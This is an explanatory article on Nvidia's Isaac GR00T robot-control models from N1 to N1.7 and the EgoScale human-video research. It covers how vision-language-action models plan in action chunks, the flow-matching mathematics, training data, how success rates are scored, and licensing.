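# Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N1.7: an openly released model for controlling humanoid robots

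## How a robot model turns images and instructions into movement

Isaac GR00T N1.7 is a neural network with 3 billion parameters that turns camera images, a written instruction and a robot's joint readings into movements, chiefly for humanoid robots. The chipmaker Nvidia (2026) released it in early access on 17 April 2026. Developers could download the model, already broadly trained in handling objects, and adapt it to their own robots. In its forum announcement, *EARLY ACCESS*, Nvidia stressed that the new licence let them use the adapted model in production as well as in the laboratory.

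Engineers call such a network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It has two main parts. The backbone, a vision-language model (VLM) already trained on images and text, interprets the scene and the instruction. The action head produces the movements. A robot body, with its particular joints, hands and cameras, is called an embodiment, and one VLA can control several.

### One control cycle

In a task from Nvidia's tutorials, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot stands at a shelf and has to move an apple onto a plate. A camera on the robot's head takes a colour image. Software cuts the image into patches and converts them into tokens, lists of numbers that the backbone can process alongside the tokens of the written instruction.

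The action head uses numbers that the backbone computes partway through its layers, so it doesn't need the last layers, which would normally prepare a text reply. N1.7 keeps 16 of the backbone's 28 text layers and drops the other 12, according to *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, Jetson AI Lab's tutorial for Nvidia's robot computer. *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the first model in the series, had already reported that using a middle layer's output instead of the final layer's made computation faster and robots more successful.

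The joint readings, which roboticists call proprioception, take a shorter route. A single arm and a humanoid produce lists of different lengths, and the third number in one list measures something unrelated to the third number in the other. N1.7 therefore receives an embodiment ID, an integer that selects a small encoder trained for that body. The encoder converts the readings into a list of standard size. π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, uses a cruder method, padding every robot's list with zeros to match the 18 numbers of the largest robot used (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024).

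The two streams meet in the action head, a diffusion transformer (DiT) that starts from random numbers and refines them into planned movements over several passes. Some of its layers relate the planned movements to the image and instruction features, while others relate the movements to one another and to the robot's current pose. A small decoder, also specific to the embodiment, then converts the result into commands for the robot's motors.

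The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted at once. For the apple task, Nvidia's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)* sets the chunk at 40 steps in a layout of 43 joints. At 50 steps a second, the chunk lasts 800 milliseconds. The motor controller carries out the steps while a separate whole-body controller keeps the robot balanced. Then the camera supplies a new frame and the cycle repeats.

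### Why the robot plans in chunks

The model predicts 40 steps at once, and the robot moves without consulting its camera until the next chunk arrives. Predicting in chunks counters a weakness of imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded demonstrations. A small error puts the robot in a pose slightly outside anything in the recordings, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) describes how these errors accumulate until the robot is in situations it has never encountered. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued that predicting *k* steps at a time cuts the number of decisions in a task by a factor of *k*. An attempt at the apple task lasts about 600 steps, so using chunks of 40 reduces the number of decisions from about 600 to 15.

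Chunks also help with pauses. People sometimes hold still while recording a demonstration, and a single frame of a motionless arm doesn't show a network whether the pause has just begun or is nearly over.

Executing actions in chunks makes the robot slower to react. If the apple rolls away just after a chunk begins, the robot will keep reaching for where it was. Developers can reduce this delay by executing only the first part of each chunk. Black and colleagues predicted 50 steps but asked for a new chunk after 16 steps (0.8 seconds) on their slower robots and 25 steps (0.5 seconds) on their faster ones. They also tried blending overlapping chunks but stopped because performance fell. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Questions about language prompting, bimanual shared policies, and action chunk switching*, it is reasonable with N1.6, the predecessor of N1.7, to discard the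 rest of a chunk once a subgoal is complete, though the documentation gives no minimum number of steps to execute. Developers can also train N1.7 to use shorter chunks. Nvidia's documentation mentions 20 steps as a more responsive choice, which requires more frequent calls to the model.

### Why interpretation and movement are separate

Nvidia calls the backbone System 2 and the action head System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thought and fast, automatic thought. Despite the names, the split is largely a way to save computation. The large backbone runs only once for each new observation, while the action head runs several times because it refines its output step by step.

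Black and colleagues published timings for π0 that show the saving. On a consumer graphics card with three camera images, encoding the images took 14 milliseconds, the pass over the observation took 32, and ten passes of the action part took 27 in total. If the observation pass had also run ten times, it would have taken 320 milliseconds, or 16 steps of a robot that moves at 50 steps a second. To limit the time spent on repeated passes, they kept the action part to 300 million parameters, beside a 3-billion-parameter VLM. A single action pass is fast, but several together can take longer than the backbone. In the Jetson AI Lab's measurements of N1.7 before optimisation, the action head took 68.2 milliseconds for its four passes and the backbone took 47.7.

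A second reason for separating the two parts is that they begin with different knowledge. The backbone has already learned many associations between words and images, while the action part of π0 started from scratch. Black and colleagues found that giving the robot-specific inputs their own set of weights improved performance. They also prevented the backbone from reading joint angles and half-finished movements, which were not in its earlier training. The two parts are still not independent programs. Nvidia trained both parts of GR00T N1 jointly so that the backbone's features suited the movements the action part had to produce.

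### Flow matching

A robot can reach around a cup on the left or on the right. If a network has to give one answer and is trained to minimise squared error, its best answer is the average of the two paths, which runs into the cup. Flow matching avoids this by training the network to turn random noise into a valid output, so that different noise can produce different valid movements. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on images. Black and colleagues later applied it to vision-language-action models (VLAs).

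Let *a* be an action chunk from a demonstration and *ε* a chunk of random noise of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution. A number *τ* between 0 and 1 marks the progress from noise to action. During training, the software mixes the two:

x(τ) = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. In between it moves along a straight line at a constant velocity:

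u = a − ε

The network *v* receives the mixture x(τ), the value of τ, the backbone's features *φ* and the encoded joint readings *q*. From these it has to predict the velocity. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error of that prediction, with E standing for the average over demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ:

L = E ‖v(x(τ), τ, φ, q) − (a − ε)‖²

Each training example needs only one such prediction, so training doesn't have to run the full process from noise to action. This is a large part of the method's appeal.

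At run time nobody knows *a*. The action head draws fresh noise, sets x(0) = ε, and takes *K* equal steps in the direction that the network predicts:

x(τ + 1/K) = x(τ) + (1/K)·v(x(τ), τ, φ, q)

N1.7 uses four steps by default, the number that had worked well on every robot in the experiments with GR00T N1. π0 uses ten.

Both *GR00T N1* and *π0* give the training target as noise minus action, yet add the predicted velocity at run time, which would move the robot away from the correct action. The error is in the notation, since the robots evidently work. This section uses action minus noise, as Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024) do throughout *Flow Matching Guide and Code*. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same target.

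For example, if the noise for a single joint is −0.4 and the demonstrated action is 0.8, in normalised units, the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If training draws τ = 0.5, the network receives the mixture 0.2 and should output 1.2; an output of 1.0 would add 0.04 to the loss. At run time, each of the four steps adds 1.2 / 4 = 0.3, so the joint value goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8. With the sign printed in the two papers, it would have ended at −1.6.

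Later steps can correct an early mistake. Suppose the network predicts a velocity of 1.0 on the first step, so the value reaches −0.15 instead of −0.1. The correct velocity from any point is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time, which here is 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.27. If the network predicts that velocity on the last three steps, the joint still arrives at 0.8.

With a constant velocity, one big step would have worked as well as four, but several steps help when there is more than one good answer. Suppose half of the demonstrations put the joint at 0.8 and half at −0.8, like the two ways around the cup. Pure noise doesn't indicate which to choose, so the best first prediction points at the average, and one full step from −0.4 would land on 0. A perfectly trained network that takes four steps gets a new prediction after each. The value moves to −0.3 and then −0.23, −0.8,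 the nearer answer, becomes more likely, and the last step lands at about −0.79.

Four steps is still a small number. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark of generative models, attributes the smaller number of steps in flow matching to its straighter paths from noise to output, compared with older diffusion methods. Every extra step requires another pass through the action head. Black and colleagues also adjusted the training by drawing τ more often from the noisy end, reasoning that a camera image and joint readings already narrow down the right movement a great deal, so most of the difficulty lies in the first rough guess and much less in the final refinement. The GR00T N1 researchers copied this setting.

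### Pretraining, post-training and zero-shot use

All of this training requires observations paired with the correct movements, and such pairs are rare. Language models can learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, but hardly anyone has a reason to publish a stream of joint angles. *GR00T N1* states that "no Internet of humanoid robot datasets exist". Most robot data come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, so each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's work. The GR00T N1 team had collected 88 hours of it in-house. Pooling recordings from many laboratories is of limited help because the robots differ in their joints, sensors and methods of control.

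Developers therefore split training into two stages. The first, pretraining, uses whatever large and varied data they can find. For N1.7, Nvidia reports using about 32,000 hours of real robot demonstrations and video of people at work, plus about 8,000 hours from simulation. The second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, uses data for one robot or task. Nvidia fine-tuned its apple-moving version, *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), on 402 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a real G1 with a headset.

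Black and colleagues point out that clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a robot trained only on them never sees how to recover from one. Messier, more varied data include recoveries but also clumsy behaviour. They pretrained their model on the broad mixture and then post-trained it on the clean data. The resulting robot tried to act as in the clean demonstrations, but could draw on the recoveries it had learned when something went wrong. The simplest tasks needed five hours of post-training data, and the most complex needed 100 hours or more.

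Zero-shot use skips post-training. The term strictly means testing a model on a task without training it on any examples of that task, but Nvidia uses it more loosely for N1.7. In the code's README, the company offers zero-shot use of the base model on robot bodies that were part of the pretraining, and it directs owners of other robots to fine-tuning. Other robots need fine-tuning because the model has no trained encoder to read their joints and no trained decoder to drive their motors. A good zero-shot result on a familiar robot is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will work on a new one.

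### What a success rate measures

Developers usually report performance as a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Studies define completion differently, and some give partial credit. In one test of the pretrained GR00T N1, the robot had to pass an object from its left hand to its right and put it on a shelf. The researchers gave half a point for a correct grasp without a correct placement, and the published success rate of 76.6 percent represents 11.5 points out of 15. Black and colleagues scored putting a plastic container into a microwave out of four, with one point for opening the door, so a robot that only opened the door on every attempt would score 25 percent.

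The number of attempts matters as much. GR00T N1 also scored 11 out of 15, or 73.3 percent, on placing unfamiliar objects, a result with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 100 trials, the standard error would be about 4 points. A sample run in Nvidia's tutorial for N1.7 prints a perfect success rate after one episode, but the company advises running 100 episodes for a representative figure, or 1,000 for a stronger one. Nvidia also warns in the README that results can vary by 5 to 6 percent between fine-tuning runs because of random changes to the training images, so a lead of two or three points over another model on a single run is weak evidence that the model is better.

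### Open weights, open code and open data

A company can call a model open after publishing its weights, code or training data. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download, though the licence may restrict their use. Developers need them to run and fine-tune the model without training it themselves. Open code shows how the network is built and includes the programs for training and running it. Open training data would let outsiders check what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, retrain it from scratch.

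Nvidia published the weights and code of N1.7. The backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, is a separate download, and users must first accept a licence. According to Nvidia's model card, the pretraining data consists of 13 datasets with 21.6 million data points. The card links to public datasets used for the fine-tuned versions, but not to the pretraining collection. Without that collection, a laboratory can still adapt N1.7 to its own robot and measure the result, but it cannot repeat the pretraining or be certain whether a supposedly new task resembles something in the pretraining data.

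## GR00T N1, N1.5 and N1.6, March to December 2025

Nvidia published three versions of the model before N1.7, all in 2025. They have the same layout of backbone and action head, but differ in which parts Nvidia trained, what data it used and what it trained the network to predict.

### N1: learning from video without recorded movements

Nvidia launched GR00T N1, the first of a family of models, on 18 March 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). It has 2.2 billion parameters, of which 1.34 billion are in its backbone, a vision-language model (VLM) named Eagle-2. N1 predicts 16 steps at a time, which takes 63.9 milliseconds on an L40, a data-centre graphics card.

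The pretraining data totaled about 8,376 hours. Real robots account for 3,289 hours, including 1,979 from one collection, AgiBot-Alpha. Another 2,517 hours show people cooking, assembling things and using tools, mostly filmed from their own point of view. Simulators produced 1,743 hours and video-generating models 827. Nvidia ran its real-robot tests on the Fourier GR-1 humanoid, but its 88 hours of teleoperation on that robot made up about one percent of the total.

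Flow matching needs a demonstrated movement as its target, but a video of someone chopping garlic doesn't include joint angles. For such video, *GR00T N1* uses "latent actions". An encoder network receives two frames a short time apart and compresses the change between them into a list of numbers. A decoder must then reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the list. Because the decoder has no other information about what changed, the list comes to represent the motion. The researchers ran the trained encoder over all the video and trained N1 to predict the lists as if they were commands for another robot body. Pairs of frames with similar lists showed the same motion, such as a right arm moving to the left, in several robots and in people.

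Nvidia also used an inverse dynamics model on generated robot video. This network estimates the motor commands that lead from one frame to another. It learns from recordings in which the commands are known, so someone has to teleoperate the robot first.

The team generated the video with image-to-video models that it had fine-tuned on its GR-1 recordings. A model took a real starting frame and a new instruction, such as to use the other hand, and produced a clip of the robot carrying out the instruction. A language model that can read images then checked eight frames of each clip to catch clips that didn't follow the instruction. One second of video took two minutes to generate on an L40 GPU, and the whole set took about 105,000 GPU-hours.

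Generating data in simulation took far fewer resources. DexMimicGen cuts a few dozen human demonstrations into segments that each involve one object, shifts the segments to fit new object positions and replays them in a simulator, keeping only the successful attempts. In 11 hours it produced 780,000 trajectories, which Nvidia equates with 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Nvidia also reported that adding synthetic data to real data improved N1's performance by 40 percent, but it named no tasks or success rates, so the figure is hard to interpret.

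### What N1 could do

The N1 team compared the model with Diffusion Policy, an established imitation-learning method that starts without pretraining. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks for a single arm, N1 succeeded in 32.1 percent of attempts and Diffusion Policy in 25.6 percent. On 24 tabletop tasks with a simulated GR-1, the rates were 50.0 and 32.7 percent. For nine two-armed tasks, the main text of *GR00T N1* gives rates of 66.5 and 56.1 percent, but the task-by-task results in the appendix average 58.5 and 46.9 percent. N1's lead is about the same in both. Each score is the best among the last five saved copies of the network, which slightly inflates the results for every model.

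On the eight RoboCasa tasks that involve picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, N1's average success rate was about 2 percent, slightly below Diffusion Policy's 3 percent. N1's lead in the overall average came from tasks involving doors, taps and buttons.

Results were better on the real GR-1. Operators spent 15 minutes to 3 hours collecting data for each task. After post-training on all of that data, N1 averaged 76.8 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for Diffusion Policy. With a tenth of the data, N1 averaged 42.6 percent, close to Diffusion Policy's score with all of it, while Diffusion Policy dropped to 10.2 percent. Most tasks had only ten attempts, with partial credit, so the averages are more reliable than the scores for single tasks.

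Post-training could also remove an ability. In one trial, the researchers put an apple to the left of the robot's hands and instructed the robot to place it in a basket. The pretrained model picked it up with the left hand, passed it to the right and finished the task, though its movements were jerky. The post-trained model failed because every demonstration in its task data used only the right hand.

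By the team's own account, N1 was mainly a model for short tasks at a table.

### DreamGen: training on generated video

N1's generated clips mostly showed the robot picking things up and putting them down, as its operators had done. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could learn a kind of movement that nobody had demonstrated on it.

Nvidia's researchers started with 2,884 recordings of the GR-1 picking up and placing objects, and fine-tuned a video model on them. To keep what the model had learned from internet video, they trained only a small set of added weights. Then they photographed a scene, typed an instruction, such as to water flowers, and had the model generate a video of the robot doing it. An inverse dynamics model estimated the robot's movements from the video. They trained GR00T N1 on these pairs of videos and movements. Generated video contains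 no joint readings, so they filled those inputs with zeros.

The researchers trained N1 on 14 new behaviours, using 50 generated videos for each and no real demonstrations. It averaged 43.2 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for an N1 trained only on the real pick-and-place recordings. Some of that 11.2 percent was partial credit, such as half a point for lifting the bottle in the pouring task. With the generated videos, the robot scored 95 percent at watering flowers and 90 percent at hitting a keyboard, but only 15 percent at lighting a candle and 10 percent at closing a lunchbox. It averaged 28.5 percent on 13 tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, where the researchers had taken photographs but recorded no robot movements. Without the generated data, it scored zero on those tasks.

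These rates are low for a working robot, but the baseline could hardly do the tasks at all. The generated data also helped with tasks the robot had been shown, raising the average success rate from 37 to 46.4 percent on four GR-1 tasks with few real demonstrations, mostly ten each.

The method saves operators' time but uses a lot of computing. Generating 240,000 samples for RoboCasa took 1,500 L40 GPUs 54 hours, or 81,000 GPU-hours. Success in that test rose with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. Somebody also had to supply every starting image. Both the video model and the inverse dynamics model were trained on teleoperation recordings of the same robot, and Jang and colleagues left open the case of a robot with no recordings.

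Nvidia turned the method into a product, GR00T-Dreams, and added a step in which another model discards clips of failed attempts. Nvidia reports in *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* that it used GR00T-Dreams to generate data for N1.5 in 36 hours, instead of the nearly three months that manual collection would have taken. The 36 hours presumably exclude the training of N1.5, which ran for 250,000 steps on about a thousand H100 cards.

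### N1.5: a frozen backbone

Nvidia trained N1 with the backbone's language layers frozen, meaning their parameters stayed fixed, but not the image encoder. For the next version, described in *GR00T N1.5* (11 June 2025), it froze the whole VLM during both pretraining and post-training and simplified the connection between the image encoder and the language layers. Nvidia found that these changes greatly improved how well the robot followed instructions and generalized, but didn't explain why. A plausible reason is that robot datasets repeat a small vocabulary of objects and verbs, and a backbone that keeps training on them can lose associations it learned from far more varied images and text.

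A frozen backbone can't adapt to the robot, so its starting quality matters more. Nvidia replaced Eagle-2 with a version of Eagle 2.5 tuned to find objects from descriptions. On test images from the GR-1, the new model drew boxes around named objects that scored 40.4 for overlap with the correct boxes, compared with 35.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM of similar size.

### FLARE: predicting the features of a future image

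N1.5 had a second training objective. *FLARE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a robot model should predict both a movement and a compact summary of what its camera will see afterward. Earlier systems generated the future image itself, which takes a large model, slows the robot down and puts much of the effort into textures that don't matter for a grasp.

The researchers add 32 extra tokens to the action head's input, beside the joint readings and the noisy action chunk. These tokens pass through the same layers and exchange information with the action tokens. Partway through, at layer 6 of 8 in the main experiments, a small network converts them into a prediction *f*. Meanwhile, a separate encoder summarises the image that the camera recorded at the end of the chunk, giving a target *g*. The added loss is lowest when *f* and *g* point in the same direction:

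L = L(action) − λ·cos(f, g)

Here L(action) is the flow-matching loss, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Both terms are averaged over the training examples. The weight λ was 0.2, the same as in N1.5. The future image is used only during training.

On the 24 simulated GR-1 tasks, the added objective raised success from 44.0 to 55.0 percent. Training the plain version for twice as long left it at 44.1 percent, so extra training doesn't account for the difference. The best summary came from an encoder that the researchers had trained to predict robot actions. With a general-purpose image encoder, success reached only 50.9 percent. On the real GR-1, the plain version often knocked over a can or bottle close to the hand, while the FLARE version moved around or over it.

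FLARE can also learn from human video without inventing movements for it. When a clip has no recorded actions, training drops the action loss and keeps the prediction of the future. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five objects that needed unfamiliar grasps, such as a large roll of tape that the robot had to take from above. For each object, they filmed 150 human demonstrations with a head-mounted camera and recorded ten on the robot. The robot then scored 80 percent, with half credit for a grasp without a correct placement. This was roughly twice its score without the human video. With a single robot demonstration per object, it reached up to 60 percent. The people in the videos performed much the same tasks as the robot in a controlled setting, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary footage of daily life would help as much.

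### How N1.5 compared with N1

Nvidia tested both versions in simulation, on the GR-1 and on the Unitree G1. All figures are success rates in percent, except those in the row on choosing the correct fruit.

| Test | N1 | N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 30 demonstrations per task | 17.4 | 47.5 |
| Simulated GR-1, no demonstrations of the tasks | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Simulated GR-1, 30 demonstrations per task | 43.2 | 47.4 |
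| Real GR-1, correct fruit chosen | 46.6 | 93.3 |
| Real GR-1, correct fruit placed on the plate | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Real GR-1, ten novel objects, zero-shot | 0 | 15.0 |
| Twelve new behaviours from DreamGen | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Real G1, fruit onto a plate, 1,000 demonstrations | 44.0 | 98.8 |

In the most revealing test, two fruits lie on a table and the instruction names the one to put on a plate. Picking at random would be right half the time. N1 chose correctly in 46.6 percent of attempts, no better than chance. It consistently put some fruit on the plate, so it had learned the movement but made little use of the instruction. N1.5 chose correctly in 93.3 percent of attempts and completed the task in 83.0 percent. The G1 results were similar. N1 stayed near 50 percent even after 1,000 demonstrations, while N1.5 reached 98.8 percent, and 84.2 percent with objects it had not seen before.

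N1.5 differed from N1 in its backbone, its objective and its data, so the table can't show which change mattered most. Nvidia also trained both designs on Language Table, a simulated test of following instructions, without any robot pretraining. Success rose from 52.8 percent with N1's design to 93.2 percent with N1.5's, a gain that the new pretraining data can't explain.

With 30 demonstrations per RoboCasa task, N1.5 came close to the 49.6 percent success rate that N1 reached with 300. On the simulated GR-1, N1.5 improved on N1 by only about four percentage points. N1's pretraining had already included many similar GR-1 tasks, which may have left less room for improvement.

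Novel objects remained difficult. Zero-shot success rose from 0 percent with N1 to 15 percent with N1.5. Success reached 55 percent after further training on human video with the FLARE objective, but those videos showed people handling the same objects, so the objects were no longer new to the model. Nvidia gave no corresponding figure for N1. The results on the twelve new behaviours should be read with similar caution, because N1.5 had trained on generated videos of them.

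### N1.6: a larger action head and relative movements

Nvidia (2025) announced N1.6 in September 2025, promising that a reasoning model in the backbone would turn vague instructions into step-by-step plans and handle new situations. Nvidia published the technical description, *GR00T N1.6* (2025), on 15 December.

N1.6's new backbone was an internal variant of Nvidia's Cosmos-2B VLM. Its training had included tasks about physical action, such as predicting what comes next. It could take camera images in their original proportions, while N1.5 needed squares of 224 by 224 pixels. N1.5 had a trainable four-layer network between the frozen backbone and the action head. N1.6 removed that network and instead trained the top four layers of the VLM during pretraining. This again let the model adapt its visual and language features to robot work, now in layers that already held some of the VLM's knowledge.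 The action head doubled from 16 layers to 32.

For most robots, N1.6 also switched to relative actions, which give a movement as a change from the current pose. If an elbow is at 40 degrees and should move to 46, a model with absolute actions outputs 46, while one with relative actions outputs +6. If the elbow is actually at 41 degrees, the relative command moves it smoothly to 47, while a series of absolute targets may begin with a small jerk back toward the expected path. In Nvidia's experiments, relative actions were smoother and more accurate.

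The same example shows the drawback of relative actions. An absolute target of 46 degrees corrects the one-degree error, but a relative command of +6 degrees preserves it. The model then has to detect the error from the camera and joint readings and adjust its command. It can learn to do this only from demonstrations that include such corrections, and a small dataset has few of them. Nvidia accordingly warned that relative actions tend to accumulate errors when data are scarce.

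Nvidia added several thousand hours of teleoperation data to pretraining. The data came from pairs of YAM arms, the AgiBot Genie-1, a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro and a Unitree G1 that handled objects while moving about. The G1 recordings extended training beyond the tabletop tasks of N1. A whole-body controller still handled balance. According to an Nvidia developer article, it had learned by trial and error in simulation. A version of N1.6 fine-tuned for navigation sent that controller the speed at which to move.

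Nvidia reported that N1.6 outperformed N1.5 in simulation and on the YAM arms, the Genie-1 and the G1. It also reported that N1.6 learned faster in post-training but overfitted more easily, meaning that it fitted the details of a small dataset and handled new situations less well. The team countered this by altering the training images more heavily, restricting how much the model could rely on joint readings, and mixing pretraining data back in. If a robot still performed badly, Nvidia recommended DAgger, in which people correct the robot's own attempts and add the corrections to the training data. This provides the examples of recovery that relative actions need, but requires more work from operators.

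Following instructions across many tasks and generalizing to tasks unlike those in training remained "challenging for current VLA models". Labelling the steps of a task in finer detail helped the robot follow instructions but didn't make it reliable. This assessment was much more modest than the claims made in September about common sense and prior knowledge.

### Slow data and research-only weights

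At the end of 2025, improving the models still depended on recordings of people steering robots, which grew only as fast as operators could make them. DreamGen multiplied existing recordings but needed some to start with, and the FLARE experiments with human video used at least one robot demonstration per object. Human video was the obvious source of more data because filming it doesn't require a robot. But N1 had used only about 2,500 hours of it, and Nvidia had yet to show that much larger amounts would make a robot more skilful. Its researchers studied this in EgoScale, published in February 2026.

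Licensing also limited what companies could do with the models. Nvidia's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* model card describes the weights as "ready for non-commercial use", and its *Safety & Security* sheet for N1.6 binds users to a restrictive licence. A manufacturer could download N1.6, train it on its own robot and test it in the laboratory, but could not put the resulting model into a product.

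## EgoScale: learning dexterity from human video, February 2026

Nvidia's *EgoScale*, published on 19 February 2026, examines how much a robot can learn from video of people's hands. The researchers trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. They then fine-tuned it for a robot whose human-sized hands each have 22 degrees of freedom (DoF), or independent joint movements. In its April post on N1.7, Nvidia called EgoScale the central research behind the model.

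### Turning video into robot movements

Most of the footage shows people at work. Retail and consumer goods account for 20.1 percent of the hours. Fashion, repair services, and food and drink each account for between 11 and 12 percent, and homes account for 9.5 percent. Common tasks include folding clothes, cleaning shoes, potting plants and assembling boxes. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate that all publicly released robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, which is roughly the size of Nvidia's collection of human video.

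A small part of the footage, 829 hours, comes from *EgoDex*, an Apple dataset with unusually good labels (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 194 tabletop tasks, recorded with a Vision Pro headset that tracked every joint of the wearer's hands during filming. For most of the other footage, software estimated hand poses from the images afterward, which makes the labels noisier.

A camera on someone's head moves with the wearer, so a hand that is holding still can drift across the image. The software therefore estimates the camera's motion as well as the positions of 21 points on each hand, and combines the two to find the path of the wrist. EgoScale stores this path as relative movement. If T(t) is the wrist's position and orientation at time t, the movement up to a later time t′ is:

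T(t)⁻¹ · T(t′)

This value doesn't depend on where the person stood or how long their arm was, so it can also describe a robot's wrist.

Fingers are harder because a robot hand has different proportions and joints from a human one. In a step called retargeting, an optimisation program searches, for each frame, for the 22 joint angles that bring the robot's fingers closest to the shape of the human hand within each joint's limits. It starts from the solution for the previous frame, and a filter then smooths the angles. The resulting labels describe how the fingers moved but not how hard they pressed.

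EgoScale's labels have the same form as robot commands, unlike the latent actions N1 learned from human video, so the model can learn from them directly by flow matching. The video still has no joint readings to use as input, so a learned placeholder replaces them.

The team tested whether the finger labels helped. A model pretrained on wrist movement alone did badly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Another model learned the positions and orientations of the fingertips, which a small network then converted into joint angles. It did better on some tasks, but small fingertip errors could produce implausible finger poses. Pretraining on joint angles gave the most consistent results.

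*SHAPE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar weakness on a robot with 22-DoF hands. The positions of five fingertips give 15 numbers, too few to determine 22 joint angles. After fine-tuning on robot demonstrations, the models' average scores on six tasks were 0.17 to 0.28 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they commanded the joints directly than when they commanded the wrists and fingertips.

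### Three stages of training

EgoScale adds a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. For this stage, people and a teleoperated robot performed matching activities so that the model could connect human movements with the robot's cameras and joints. Nvidia reports using about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings.

| Stage | Data | Training steps | Examples per step |
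|---|---|---|---|
| Human pretraining | 20,854 hours of egocentric video | 100,000 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training | About 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings | 50,000 | 2,048 |
| Post-training | Usually 100 robot demonstrations per task | 10,000 | 512 |

The first stage used 256 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and updated all of the model's parameters, including the backbone, which had stayed frozen in N1.5. Training on such varied footage presumably makes a backbone less likely to lose what it had already learned. During mid-training, which used a far smaller dataset, the team continued to train the action head and the backbone's image encoder but froze the rest of the backbone.

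### Results on a 22-DoF hand

The test robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid, fitted with Sharpa Wave hands. Its base and torso stayed fixed. It had to roll up a T-shirt and put it into a basket, slide one card off a tight deck and insert it into the correct holder, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and transfer liquid between two tubes with a syringe. Operators recorded 20 demonstrations of the shirt task and 100 of each of the others.

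The researchers compared four starting points for post-training: no pretraining, the aligned set alone, human video alone, and human video followed by the aligned set. They trained each version twice with different random seeds and usually ran ten trials per trained model, so most results are based on 20 trials per task. For the bottle task, Nvidia reports 16 trials per trained model in one place and 12 in another.

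Training on human video and then the aligned set gave the best overall results, improving the average success rate by 54 percent over no pretraining. Human video alone improved the average completion score, which includes partial credit, by more than 55 percent. Nvidia doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, but percentage points fit the other results better. The model trained on 20,000 hours of video scored 0.71 for completion. If its gain were a relative 55 percent, the model without pretraining would have scored about 0.46, well above the 0.30 of a model trained on 1,000 hours.

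Human video alone also beat the aligned set alone on most tasks, even though the aligned set included recordings of the actual robot, which is good evidence that the breadth of the video helped. N1.6 had been pretrained on thousands of hours of robot data, but none of the four versions in this experiment had. The experiment shows that human video is much better than no pretraining, but not how it compares with a large robot dataset.

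Partial credit could make up much of a completion score. In the card task, the robot received 0.5 for lifting a single card, even if the card never reached the holder.

### One robot demonstration, and a three-fingered hand

The team next tested whether the robot could learn a new task from a single teleoperated demonstration. The two test tasks, folding shirts and unscrewing water bottles, were not in the aligned set. The model with both earlier stages scored 0.88 on the shirts and 0.55 on the bottles, while models that lacked either stage failed. Nvidia calls these scores success rates, though it gives partial credit when grading these tasks.

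"One-shot" refers only to the robot data. The model also trained on 100 human demonstrations of the shirt task and 100 for each of three bottles, recorded to match the robot's set-up. The shirt task also resembled earlier training, since the aligned set included towel folding and folding clothes was among the most frequent activities in the pretraining video. The experiment shows that human demonstrations can replace nearly all of the robot demonstrations for a new task when the robot has already practised related movements.

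Nvidia also moved the model to a Unitree G1 with shorter arms and three-fingered hands of 7 DoF each. The relative wrist movements carried over unchanged. For the fingers, the team added small encoders and decoders specific to the G1 and included some G1 recordings in mid-training. This version beat models trained with only one of the two earlier stages on two tasks: putting a pen into a container, and passing plates between the hands before placing them in a rack. Training on the same G1 recordings without the human video gave worse results, so the G1 recordings can't explain the whole gain. The transfer still required those recordings, so it was not zero-shot.

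### The scaling law

To measure the effect of data size, the researchers pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video and fine-tuned each one on the robot tasks without mid-training. Average completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or about 0.095 for each doubling of the data.

They also measured how well each model predicted human movement in 2,000 videos kept out of training. At 20 random moments in each video, the model generated 16 action chunks from different random noise. The researchers averaged the 16 and calculated the mean squared difference from the person's wrist and finger movements. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of training video, this error fell at first and then levelled off or rose, a sign of overfitting. Using the lowest error of each model, they fitted a formula:

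L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

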